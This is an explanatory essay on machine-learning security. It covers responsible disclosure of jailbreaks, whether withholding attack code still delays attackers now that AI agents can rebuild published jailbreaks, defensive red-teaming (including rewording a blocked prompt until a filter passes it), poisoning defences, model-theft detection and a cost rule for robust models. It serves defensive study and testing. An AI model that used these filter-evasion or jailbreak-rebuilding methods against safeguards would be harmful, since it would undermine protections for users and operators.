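A researcher with a new jailbreak may find no company willing to treat it as a security flaw. Even a company with a channel for reporting flaws may not act on a report. Piao and colleagues describe a team that told providers of commercial language software that a single imperceptible change to a text's encoding could disrupt their products. The team got little response, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

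Legal risk can also discourage researchers from contacting a company. Of the policies that mention AI, 67% promise some protection from legal action, compared with 18% of the others.

### Whether withholding code still buys time

Withholding code mainly delays attackers who can't write it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe expected released code to matter most to less capable attackers, because more capable ones could rebuild it from the paper. AI agents now give less capable attackers some of that ability. Fang and colleagues' agents rebuilt published jailbreaks in about half an hour on average, some from the papers' text alone.

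Suppose a developer needs 90 days after publication to repair a weakness, and attackers with public code would start after 20 days. The product is then exposed for 70 days. If withholding the code delays the attackers by 60 days, the exposure falls to 10 days. If an agent can rebuild the code in a day, withholding it shortens the exposure by only one day, to 69.

Telling the developer 90 days before publication removes the exposure in all three cases, if the developer fixes the weakness in that time and nobody else finds the attack first. So as agents improve, coordinated disclosure becomes more valuable compared with withholding code, at least for weaknesses a developer can fix.

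Withholding code probably still delays attacks that require training a model or producing malware that still runs, since agents are less reliable at such work. Nobody has measured the delay. Withholding the code of a jailbreak achieves little if the paper prints a working prompt.

Missing code also delays defenders, and may delay them more than attackers. An attacker needs only one attack that works, while a company that tests its model thoroughly needs to run many. Researchers can reduce this problem by sharing the code privately with companies whose products are at risk.

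They can also release rough research code without turning it into an easy-to-use tool. Shevlane and Dafoe treat such tools as a separate item that authors can publish or withhold. Litvak found that criminals rarely adopted hacking tools that required deeper understanding, which suggests that the distinction matters. Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest putting extra work into defensive tools and publishing those first.

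### How defenders use the same papers

Defenders can start by searching for published attacks, as an attacker would, with the advantage of knowing their own system. They can also read papers on defences, which might have helped Cylance.

The next step is to run the relevant attacks before release, using an attack library or a tool such as Counterfit or Arsenal. Testers don't need to try every variation. According to ICLR Blogposts, researchers still test language models with the original GCG attack instead of its slightly improved successors.

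Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model is safe, because nobody designed the published attacks for this company's defences. A tester should also try to adapt each attack, as a determined attacker would. For example, if the company's filter blocks the original prompt, the tester should reword the prompt until it gets through or they run out of ideas.

Companies can also limit what they reveal about a model's architecture. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time when the attacker had imperfect knowledge of the system, compared with 100% when the attacker knew everything about it. But many image systems start from networks trained on ImageNet, a public collection of pictures, so an attacker can guess part of the design even if the company never mentions it.

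Secrecy also hinders research. Rando argues that closed systems have become harder to break in practice, but outsiders can no longer tell whether the underlying models are improving. A company can partly avoid this problem by giving outside testers, under an agreement, the details it leaves out of its public documents.

Attackers can learn as much from a model's answers as from its documents. Raff and colleagues recommend that a face recognition service return only "match" or "no match", because an attacker could use a precise score to see whether each small change to a picture was helping.

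### Checks outside the model

Many protections don't require changing the model. Raff and colleagues suggest defending against evasion by making people register with a credit card or a security key before they can send inputs, so that an attacker has to get past registration as well as fool the model. Fixed, human-written rules can catch some of the inputs that the model gets wrong, and regular retraining can make an attack stop working before it has been worth the attacker's effort.

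A company can defend against poisoning by digitally signing each training example together with its label. If anyone later alters the picture or the label, the signature no longer matches, and the company can go back to an earlier version of the data. This doesn't help with examples that were malicious before the company signed them. An attacker could plant altered pictures at the source or get hired to label data, so it also makes sense to have several people label each example.

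Raff and colleagues rated poisoning as unrealistic for most companies in 2023. That seems too optimistic for models trained on web data, because the attack with expired web addresses cost little and required no access to the victim's systems.

Unusual behaviour can reveal an attempt to steal a model. Raff and colleagues imagine a customer of a translation service who appears to live in France but requests translations between many pairs of languages, none of which includes French. The customer may have a good reason, so the service might ask about it before blocking the account.

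These checks are weaker when attackers can study the whole product offline, as with Cylance's antivirus software, because registration and query limits don't apply. Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable defences in that situation.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

A robust model is one that attackers can't reliably manipulate. Developers can train models to be more robust, but such models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Training one can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing power. Raff and colleagues give a simple rule for deciding whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile.

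Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Suppose that every attack fools the normal model. Its error rate is then

(1 − p)(1 − A) + p.

The first part covers mistakes on ordinary inputs and the second covers the attacks. The robust model's accuracy is A − z, so its error rate is 1 − A + z. If all errors cost the same and the extra training is free, the robust model is better when

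z < A × p.

For a normal model with 95% accuracy, the rule gives the following limits.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Largest worthwhile loss of accuracy | Lowest acceptable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.095 points | 94.905% |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 94.05% |
| 5% | 4.75 points | 90.25% |

In the second row, 100 of every 10,000 inputs are attacks. The normal model gets 495 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs wrong and misses all 100 attacks, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05% accuracy also makes 595 errors.

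The rule assumes that the robust model stops every attack, so that it gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as ordinary ones. No existing method is that good. If the robust model stopped only half of the attacks, the largest worthwhile loss in the second row would fall from 0.95 points to about 0.48.

The assumption about the normal model also favours robustness. If only 33% of attacks fooled the normal model, as in the study of attackers with imperfect knowledge, the limit would be 0.28 points even if the robust model stopped every attack.

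The decision can reverse if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error. A bank that approves a bad loan by mistake may get some of the money back, but a criminal who obtains a loan through an attack may have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the limit in the second row rises to about 8.7 points, so an accuracy of 86.3% would be acceptable.

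The extra cost of training the robust model reduces its net benefit. Suppose the model loses 0.5 points of accuracy when attacks make up 1% of inputs. It then avoids 0.45 errors per 100 inputs, or 45,000 errors over 10 million inputs. If the extra training costs $45,000, the robust model saves money only when each error costs more than $1.

In the Gmail study, adversarial training lowered the file-type detector's accuracy by more than 9 points. If all errors were equally harmful, the rule would justify that loss only if more than 9% of all files were attacks.

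Few companies know their own value of p. Raff and colleagues recommend having experts carefully check a random sample of the model's predictions. If they examine 300 random inputs and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that p is below 1%. With equal costs and 95% accuracy, it should reject any robust model that loses more than 0.95 points. The company should repeat the check whenever someone publishes an easy attack on the same model class, because the estimate can then go out of date.
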